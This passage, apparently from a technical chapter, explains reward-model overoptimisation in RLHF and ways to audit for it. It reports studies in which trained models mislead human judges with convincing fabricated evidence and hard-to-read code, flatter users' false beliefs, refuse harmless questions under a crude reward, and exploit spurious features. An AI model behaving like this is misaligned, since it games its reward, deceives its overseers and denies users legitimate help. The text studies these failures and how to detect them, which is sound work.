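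Measuring the whole curve this way takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurement by replacing the people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treating its scores as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

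They applied the pressure in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-$n$. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Best-of-16 gives $2.77 - 0.94 \approx 1.84$, and best-of-1,000 gives 5.91. The divergence grows slowly because each doubling of $n$ adds at most 0.69.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the starting policy's gold score set to 0, two formulas fitted the results:

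$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's failures pull it back down. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ | $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$ |
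| Distance at the peak | $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all gains are lost | $d = \alpha/\beta$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d = 2$, which is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 150 samples. The curve is flat near its top, so stopping early lowers the score only slightly. Best-of-16 reaches 90% of the peak score. Half the peak distance, which is a quarter of the KL divergence, gives 75%.

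Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less trustworthy at small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when it no longer helps. Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, as the first reward model in the example shows.

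### What moves the peak

Larger proxies held up better. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, while $\alpha$ stayed almost constant for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the peak depends exponentially on $\beta$, so small changes in $\beta$ have a large effect. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 3, lowering $\beta$ by 10% with $\alpha$ fixed nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and raises the peak score by about a quarter.

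More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training it on four times as many different comparisons improved the score substantially. Larger proxies didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons to pass the threshold, although the researchers note that this contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings.

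Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but true quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This differs from the simulations by Pan and colleagues, in which larger policies sometimes exploited a flawed reward that smaller ones didn't. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, so a sudden change in larger policies remains possible.

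With a stronger KL penalty, the policy stopped moving sooner, but at any given distance from the starting policy its gold score was no higher than without a penalty. The effect was the same as stopping training early. The penalised policy also had a higher proxy score at the same distance, so the gap between apparent and real quality was wider. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even the runs without a penalty were partly restrained.

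A KL budget chosen for one method can't be reused for another either. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, and also used more before it overoptimised. A policy can drift in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting either score. When the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning's gold score peaked slightly higher.

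### What more labels buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The reasoning treats optimisation as choosing from a pool of outputs whose qualities are independent and normally distributed. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ outputs, and the best of $N$ normal values lies about $\sqrt{2 \log N}$ standard deviations above the average. The labels impose a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different outputs, and the labels contain no information about any others. If only a fraction $p$ of outputs is relevant to a given request, about $2pM$ of the labelled ones are useful. With $\sigma$ for the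 standard deviation of quality, the upper bound is

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and the KL budget is large. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7 and the bound is about 4.2 standard deviations. With 3 million, the logarithm is 11.0 and the bound is about 4.7, so ten times as many comparisons raise the bound by an eighth. With only 600 comparisons, the bound is 2.3, and doubling it takes about 2,400 times as many.

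The bound also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. With 300,000 comparisons, a budget above 8.7 can't raise the ceiling and only gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy. In practice, $p$ is hard to know because it represents how much labels on one request help with another.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drawn from answers to as many as 1,000 requests. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests, tried best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$, and recorded the highest average gold score for each proxy. The table gives the share of the variation in these peaks that each formula explained, for labels without noise:

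| Proxy size | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 99.2% | 99.0% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| 4 billion, reweighted answers | 97.0% | 96.3% | 72.1% | 47.6% |

In the second row, the researchers imitated reinforcement learning with a KL penalty by giving high-scoring answers more weight instead of picking only the top-scoring one.

The experiment clearly rules out steady growth with the number of labels. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because it fitted significantly better than the plain logarithm for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. When the researchers added realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The difference hardly matters for planning a labelling budget, since both formulas predict sharply diminishing returns.

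The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall after it. The researchers found each peak from the gold scores, which a cleaning project doesn't have. Someone with only a proxy would have to estimate when to stop from a sample of human judgements. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human labels or by training a policy.

### The same curve without a reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting policy $\pi_0$ as the reference. The implicit reward for an answer $y$ is a constant times $\log \pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, where $\pi$ is the policy being trained.

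Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. Summary quality rose and then fell with all three methods. When the constraint was loose, the models often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

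Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the GPT-4 results well, but a simple parabola in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls. The accuracy with which a policy's implicit reward predicted people's choices was also a poor guide to the quality of its summaries, so a designer can't use it to decide when to stop optimising.

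These methods don't search for answers that a fixed reward model overrates, so the fall needs another explanation. Rafailov and colleagues point out that comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Suppose there are three answers, $A$, $B$ and $C$, and two people disagree about whether $A$ is better than $B$. The training loss is lowest when $A$ and $B$ are equally likely. A policy can achieve this by giving $A$ half the time and $B$ the other half, or by almost always giving $C$, which nobody has judged.

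The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls overoptimisation remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. This is a fair summary of the general pattern, though the largest model trained with IPO is a partial exception.

### Filtering data too hard

Filtering training text with a quality classifier also optimises for a learned score, because a stricter filter keeps only higher-scoring text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, filtered web pages with a classifier similar to the one used for GPT-3. The filters discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, but each training set was 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text couldn't explain the results. As the filter became stricter, the language models' average performance across 13 tasks improved at first, then got worse.

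Gao suspected that the classifier was selecting pages that resembled its good examples, which came from links shared on Reddit. In support of this, stricter filters eventually removed a growing share of pages that resembled books or medical abstracts, even though such text is not low in quality.

Later results don't always show a fall. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, trained small language models on text chosen with five different sets of good examples. For four of the sets, stricter filtering generally kept improving scores on a science test. For the fifth, a set of mathematical web pages, the strictest filter lowered the score, probably because the selection became too specialised.

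The same filter could also be too strict by one measure and not strict enough by another. For four of the five sets, the researchers found that the strictest filters didn't produce the models that best predicted the good examples themselves. With some sets, the model predicted them worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

### How far to trust a gold model

A gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement, and it can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, the policy had to answer the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, which looks like a clear case of overoptimisation. But the best of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water in, and it scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer.

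Gold and proxy models may also make the same errors. All the models in the 2022 experiment belonged to the GPT-3 family. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the gold score keeps rising while people's opinion of the answers falls, and the measured peak comes later than the true one. Aouad and colleagues used gold and proxy models from different families, which should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. A gold model also can't reveal the errors people make when labelling, such as choosing an answer that only looks right.

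Simulated labels can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) trained language models to follow instructions using labels from people, from a varied group of simulated labellers with added noise, and from GPT-4 with a single prompt. As optimisation pressure increased, quality rose and then fell with the human labels and the noisy simulation. When the single GPT-4 labeller was used for both training and evaluation, measured quality never fell, and best-of-1,024 scored much better than reinforcement learning, although human judges ranked reinforcement learning higher.

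GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human labellers 68% of the time, slightly more often than another person did (66%). A check on agreement alone would therefore have favoured GPT-4's labels, even though they hid the fall in true quality. *AlpacaFarm* suggests that inconsistent labels cause this fall by making the reward model worse. Inconsistency can't be the whole cause, since Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled without any noise and their proxies still failed.

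Together, the studies give good evidence that true quality usually peaks and then falls as optimisation continues, and that the peak comes later with a better reward model. They don't establish a safe KL divergence for a new task. A team cleaning tables would have to find its own by having people judge samples at several levels of optimisation.

### Why no proxy is safe against every policy

It would be simpler to find a proxy that a policy could optimise without limit. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Otherwise it is unhackable, and raising its average return can never lower the true average return.

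In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worth less, so the proxy is hackable. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, and the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, the proxy is unhackable because a list with fewer clean rooms never scores higher than one with more.

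The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times in ten scores 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward, so the proxy gives the higher score to cleaning only the attic, which is the worse policy.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer allows all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The first is useless, and finding the second amounts to solving the original problem.

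The proof is easiest to see when a policy can choose at random between two others at the start of each episode. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions then gives a scale for measuring every other policy. For example, a third policy might truly be as good as a mixture with 30% of the best policy, while the proxy scores it the same as a mixture with 50%. A 40% mixture would then be truly better than the third policy, but the proxy would score it lower. To avoid every such reversal, the proxy and the true reward must place each policy at the same point on the scale.

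For any finite list of policies, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the policies must differ in more than one way. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, gives no such guarantee. Even for a finite list, the theorem only establishes that such a proxy exists, and a reward model learned from labels is unlikely to be one.

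Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, a proxy is hackable if it reverses the order of a single pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to reach either policy. The pair counts even if it is reversed only because the proxy underrates excellent behaviour. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive, because it doesn't separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the goal.

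Limited optimisation can still be useful despite the theorem. Every proxy in the 2022 experiment whose gold score eventually fell was hackable by this definition, yet optimising it lightly improved the answers. Skalse and colleagues conclude that the practical ways to prevent reward hacking are to restrict the set of policies or to control how strongly training optimises the proxy. They also recommend testing the resulting policy before relying on it.

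## What policies exploit in learned rewards

When a policy earns a high learned reward for bad work, the reward model contains an error, and the right repair depends on where that error came from. The labellers may have approved of bad outcomes. The reward model may have learned to credit something that merely accompanied the good ones. Or nobody may have labelled an outcome of that kind at all. Showing the bad outcome to the labellers helps to narrow this down:

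| Source of the error | What a cleaning policy might do | How labellers would react |
|---|---|---|
| People approve of what looks right | Invent plausible records | They approve |
| An irrelevant feature went with good labels | Tidy the format and leave wrong values | They object once they check the values |
| Nobody labelled this kind of outcome | Delete the difficult rows | They object if they can see what is missing |

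Asking people about the highest-scoring outcomes, as Singh and colleagues did with their robot, can correct the last two errors but not the first, because the labellers would repeat their mistake.

### Work that only looks right

In the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports that the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the labellers. The labellers honestly reported what they saw, so a reward model that predicted their labels perfectly would still have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

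Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured a similar effect in text and code. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Human judges had three minutes to decide which answer was right, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The researchers already had the correct answers, so they could count the judges' mistakes before and after reinforcement learning:

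| | Questions, reward learned from this task | Questions, reward learned from general chats | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that judges accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. In the first, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

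The question-answering model made up evidence even before reinforcement learning, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence, such as economic statistics, was more convincing. The programming model's code became harder to read, so the judges relied more on writing their own tests. In one example, the new program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The model's earlier program had passed 58.3% of them, but its clear layout made the error easy to find.

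These models had only about 7 billion parameters, and judges with more time might have caught more errors. The researchers also had too few human judgements to learn a reward for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, which is roughly how their judges checked programs. When they rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the faulty rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

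Adding labellers can increase the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose three people judge each wrong answer independently and the majority decides. If each person accepts 41% of the wrong answers, the majority accepts 37%, but if each accepts 65%, the majority accepts 72%.

Spot checks by the developers may fail for the same reason. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. That approach had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

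Labellers therefore need more time or better evidence, such as a second camera or ready-made tests. Wen and colleagues list several ways language models could help, including writing tests and criticising each other's answers, but note that few researchers have tried these on errors that mislead people.

In a customer database, a policy can exploit a learned reward by filling in a missing phone number with an invented one that has the right length and area code. A labeller who sees only the finished table has no reason to object. Showing labellers the source of each new value would help. The team can also hide 200 phone numbers that it has already confirmed and count how many the policy restores, since an invented number will almost never match the real one.

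### Length and tidy formatting

A reward model can also learn to reward the wrong feature from correct labels. For example, it may reward length because good answers are often longer, and a policy can then raise its score by padding its answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on answers altered to be longer, more flattering, more structured, vaguer or fuller of jargon, and compared the models' preferences with people's. The mismatch was above 50% for vagueness and jargon, substantial for length and flattery, and about 15% for structured formatting. People therefore mostly share the models' preference for headings and lists, but the preference for jargon is mostly the models' own error.

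Penalizing long answers can cause other problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, added a length penalty while training a language model with 3 billion parameters. Their largest penalty, 0.08 per token, shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither had changed in training without the penalty. Scores on a multiple-choice test stayed the same, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

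Lamparth and colleagues explain that the length penalty moved the optimisation pressure from length to confidence. Leaving out caveats makes an answer shorter and also tends to raise its reward, because reward models tend to score confident-sounding answers higher. This explains the rise in confidence well, but less clearly the whole loss of accuracy, because a length penalty may also leave a model fewer words in which to work out an answer.

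Testing only the corrected reward model can miss other problems. One published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a mixed set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models gave higher rewards to shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more for training.

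To check whether correcting a learned reward has removed a bias without creating another, Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had met this standard.

In data cleaning, a policy could exploit tidy formatting the way policies exploit length in other tasks. Careful cleaners usually standardise dates as well as correcting them, so a reward model may learn to reward the standard format. A policy can then change 03/04/2024 to 2024-04-03 without knowing whether the original meant 3 April or 4 March. The new date looks better but hides the ambiguity. To separate format from accuracy, the team can add labelled pairs in which the untidy table has the right values and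 the tidy one has the wrong values.

### Agreeing with the user

Flattery can come from both the labels and the reward model, since people sometimes prefer an answer that supports their own view. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimisation makes it worse. Suppose a user states a false belief and the starting policy agrees with it with probability $p$. After ideal training with a KL penalty, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

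$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{corrects}]}$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ is the optimisation pressure. If the policy agrees 20% of the time at first and every agreeing answer scores 1 point higher, agreement rises to 40% at $\beta = 1$ and 65% at $\beta = 2$. If corrections score 1 point higher instead, agreement falls to 3% at $\beta = 2$. A small bias in the reward can thus become a large change in behaviour, and the same training can reduce flattery if the reward favours corrections.

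The researchers added a false belief to each question in a set, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, to see which case is more common. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. Best-of-$n$ selection then increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

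Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 1 point would bring agreement back to 20%. They prove that this penalty changes the trained policy as little as possible, but they haven't tested it in training. The penalty requires a detector that can tell when a belief is false and when an answer endorses it, and a policy could exploit that detector's mistakes.

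Penalties for length and flattery can also conflict. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. But in their training experiment, flattery didn't change significantly.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

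A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than an honest one, while the user ratings score it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering answer's total is 0.4 points lower than the honest one's. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights or measure how much each change contributed.

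The new signal was also one of the riskier kinds, because ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that flattery increases when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, since someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to prefer an answer that repeats it. The episode fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because many things changed at once.

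OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before releases and decided to trust the positive results. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

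A data-cleaning team could make the same mistake by adding a reward for each table that a client accepts without complaint. Clients may complain about visible gaps but never notice wrong values, so the reward would favour filling gaps with guesses. The team should count wrong values separately before and after adding the reward.

### Good predictions, bad policies

A reward model can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still train a useless policy. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, showed this with simulated robots. A program produced 52,326 comparisons for each task from the true reward, so the labels contained no human mistakes:

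| Task | Correct predictions on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these failed policies above the successful ones, so reinforcement learning had succeeded in optimizing them. The new comparisons came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data, but the trained policies did things the data didn't cover.

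In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. Speed correlated slightly with success in the training data, so the reward model added a small reward for it. Suppose this reward is 0.1 points per unit of speed, and speeds in the data range from 0 to 3. Speed then adds at most 0.3 points and rarely changes which attempt scores higher, but an arm that spins at a speed of 100 earns 10 points from it. Tien and colleagues call this causal confusion, because the model treats something correlated with success as a cause of it.

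A reward model can reward the wrong behaviour even when it relies on a relevant feature. In nearly all the feeding attempts, the spoon approached from in front of the face. The reward model learned that moving the spoon further back was better, so the policy carried it towards the back of the person's head.

Removing irrelevant features, such as joint speeds, from the reaching task greatly improved performance. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. A learned reward for feeding led to 97% success when the reward model had all the relevant features, but only 4% when it had no information about where the food went. In that case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

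Errors in the labels made the confusion worse without always lowering the test score. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%. The researchers also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, using a second model to measure the distance. The policy exploited that model too, and performance got worse.

One likely result of causal confusion in data cleaning is that the policy deletes hard cases. Suppose a table of 1,000 rows has 50 suspicious values. Good cleaners repair 40 of them and leave 10, while poor ones repair 10 and leave 40. A reward model could predict every label by counting the suspicious values that remain. A policy that deletes every row with a suspicious value leaves none, so its table scores higher than any in the training data.

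To fix this, the team can show the reward model the original table, so that missing rows are visible, and include labelled examples in which someone deleted the difficult rows. Adding a named criterion for an important result can also help. In the itch task, more data and larger reward models didn't produce a policy that could scratch, but performance rose sharply once the researchers gave the reward model a feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

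### Training a new policy on an old reward

Keeping a reward model when switching to a better policy is risky, because the reward model may have worked only for the policy that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing finished reward models and training new policies on them from scratch.

In one experiment, a policy learned to make a simulated two-legged robot called HalfCheetah run. The policy and its reward model trained together, with 2,000 comparisons in total. When this first policy trained for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, it ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward model ran worse.

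The likely reason is that the policy with more training quickly became good, so most of its labelled clips showed good running. A new policy starts out clumsy, and few labels showed which clumsy movements were better than others. The offline Pong failure had the opposite cause, since its labels came only from weak play. Labels therefore need to cover poor, middling and good performance, even after the current policy has stopped performing poorly.

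The second experiment used a grid with two rooms, where the policy earned reward for staying in one of them. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary. With a single reward network, some new policies earned much more reward than the originals, but almost as many earned almost none because they went to unfamiliar places where the network wrongly predicted reward. When the researchers averaged five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original.

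These were simple tasks with simulated labels. In another small grid, extra training for the original policy didn't harm the new policies. Averaging networks may also work less well on harder tasks. Training a new policy on the frozen reward is still a useful test because it can reveal faults that the original policy never encountered. For a cleaning project, the test should start from tables as dirty as those the first policy started with, not from tables it has already improved.

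### Whether larger models help

A more capable model has less need for shortcuts, and the coding tests in SpecBench showed a smaller gap for stronger models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, varied both the size of the model and the quality of the reward. Their models saw an image with a question and had to answer harmless questions but refuse dangerous ones. The rewards were automatic rules, not models of human labels:

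| Share of answers that exploited the reward | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the form of the answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also checks keywords from a correct answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also checks for words about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The simplest reward strongly favoured refusing, so models learned to refuse harmless questions. Larger models and models trained with the second reward did this less, but no combination of size and reward removed the problem. With the simplest reward, increasing the size from 8 to 32 billion parameters hardly helped, and 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse than before reinforcement learning. With the second reward, the largest model's answers improved on average, but 26.4% were worse.

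In several settings, exploits were even more common among answers whose reward rose during training. This is good evidence that training created some of the failures and didn't just preserve old ones. Developers can use the same comparison to decide where to look for exploits.

The third reward was meant to check whether answers used evidence from the image, but it made hacking more common at every size. Models could satisfy it by mentioning objects without examining them. On a separate chart-reading task, a language model judged the evidence instead, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the two results come from different tasks, so the type of check may not be the only reason they differ. A large model also decided which answers counted as hacking, so the exact rates depend on its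 judgement.

It is less clear that larger models help with other causes. Shapira and colleagues cite several studies in which flattery increased with model size. When Tien and colleagues enlarged a reward model, its scores matched the true reward better on the training data but worse on the trained policy's behaviour. A larger policy may also be better at persuading labellers, though Wen and colleagues didn't test this.

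*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes evidence that exploits a model learned on one task can spread beyond it, to deception and the gaming of human oversight.

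## Keeping a learned reward reliable during training

When a policy starts to exploit a reward model, the scores keep rising, so the scores can't show that anything is wrong. A team also needs human judgements that played no part in training the reward model. For a cleaning policy, the procedure could run like this:

1. Reserve a set of dirty tables for audits. The reward model never trains on these tables or on anyone's judgements of the results.
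2. Set a limit on KL divergence from the starting policy.
3. Train the policy against the reward model and save a copy, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals.
4. Audit each checkpoint by having people judge its results without knowing which checkpoint produced them.
5. Label some of the policy's latest results on other tables, retrain the reward model and begin another round.
6. Stop when audited quality stalls while the reward model's scores still rise.

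The KL limit in step 2 depends on how many labels the team has. By the formula from Aouad and colleagues, a team with ten times as many comparisons can raise the limit by only about 2.3.

A second reward model is an imperfect substitute for human auditors because it may share the first model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that trained a policy with one reward model and scored it with another, which had been trained on separate labels. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gap may have understated how much the policy exploited the first model's mistakes, because both models were built from the same pretraining data. In the paper's own experiments, an evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward model revealed less reward hacking than an independent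 language model did.

### How much an audit can detect

Suppose people judge 200 results from a checkpoint and half of them pass. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

so the true pass rate is probably between 43% and 57%. When a team compares two checkpoints, both audits contribute error, and the margin for the difference grows to about 10 points. The table shows what this means for pass rates near 50%:

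| True difference between checkpoints | Chance of detecting it with 200 results each | Results needed from each for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 9,800 |
| 5 points | 17% | 1,570 |
| 10 points | 52% | 390 |
| 14 points | 80% | 200 |
| 20 points | 98% | 100 |

An audit of 200 cleaned tables can therefore catch a collapse but will usually miss a slow decline. If checking each table takes half an hour, the audit also takes 100 hours of work per checkpoint.

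Running every checkpoint on the same dirty tables makes comparisons more precise, because some tables are easy for any two checkpoints being compared and others are hard for both. If two checkpoints get different verdicts on only 20% of the tables, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 630 tables instead of 1,570. People can also compare the two results for each table side by side. With 200 comparisons and no ties, a checkpoint that wins 114 is probably better.

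Judging single corrections is quicker than judging whole tables, but corrections in the same table tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose the team checks ten corrections in each of 20 tables, and the correlation within a table is 0.3. The 200 judgements give only as much information as about 54 independent ones, so the margin of error is 13 percentage points instead of 7.

The audit needs a random sample. Asking people about the highest-scoring results is a good way to find exploits, but the team should keep those answers separate from the random sample because those results aren't typical of the policy's work. The audit should also include some cells whose correct values the team already knows, because auditors, like labellers, can approve convincing mistakes.

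### When to stop

Here are invented results for five checkpoints, with 200 tables audited at each:

| Checkpoint | Average proxy reward | Tables that passed | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 50% | 43–57% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 62% | 55–69% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 65% | 58–72% |
| 4 | 2.6 | 63% | 56–70% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 56% | 49–63% |

The second checkpoint is clearly better than the first. After that, the proxy reward nearly triples while the pass rate never gains more than 3 points. The drop from 65% to 56% is just within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that quality fell. The team can still stop, because it has no evidence that further training helps. A workable rule is to stop when two audits in a row fail to beat the best pass rate so far while the proxy reward keeps rising. This rule would stop training at checkpoint 5.

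The audits can't distinguish between checkpoints 2 and 3, so checkpoint 2 is the safer choice because it has moved less from the starting policy. The team should audit its chosen checkpoint again on new tables, because the highest-scoring of ten equally good checkpoints will look about 5 points better than it is by luck.

### Repeated rounds of labels

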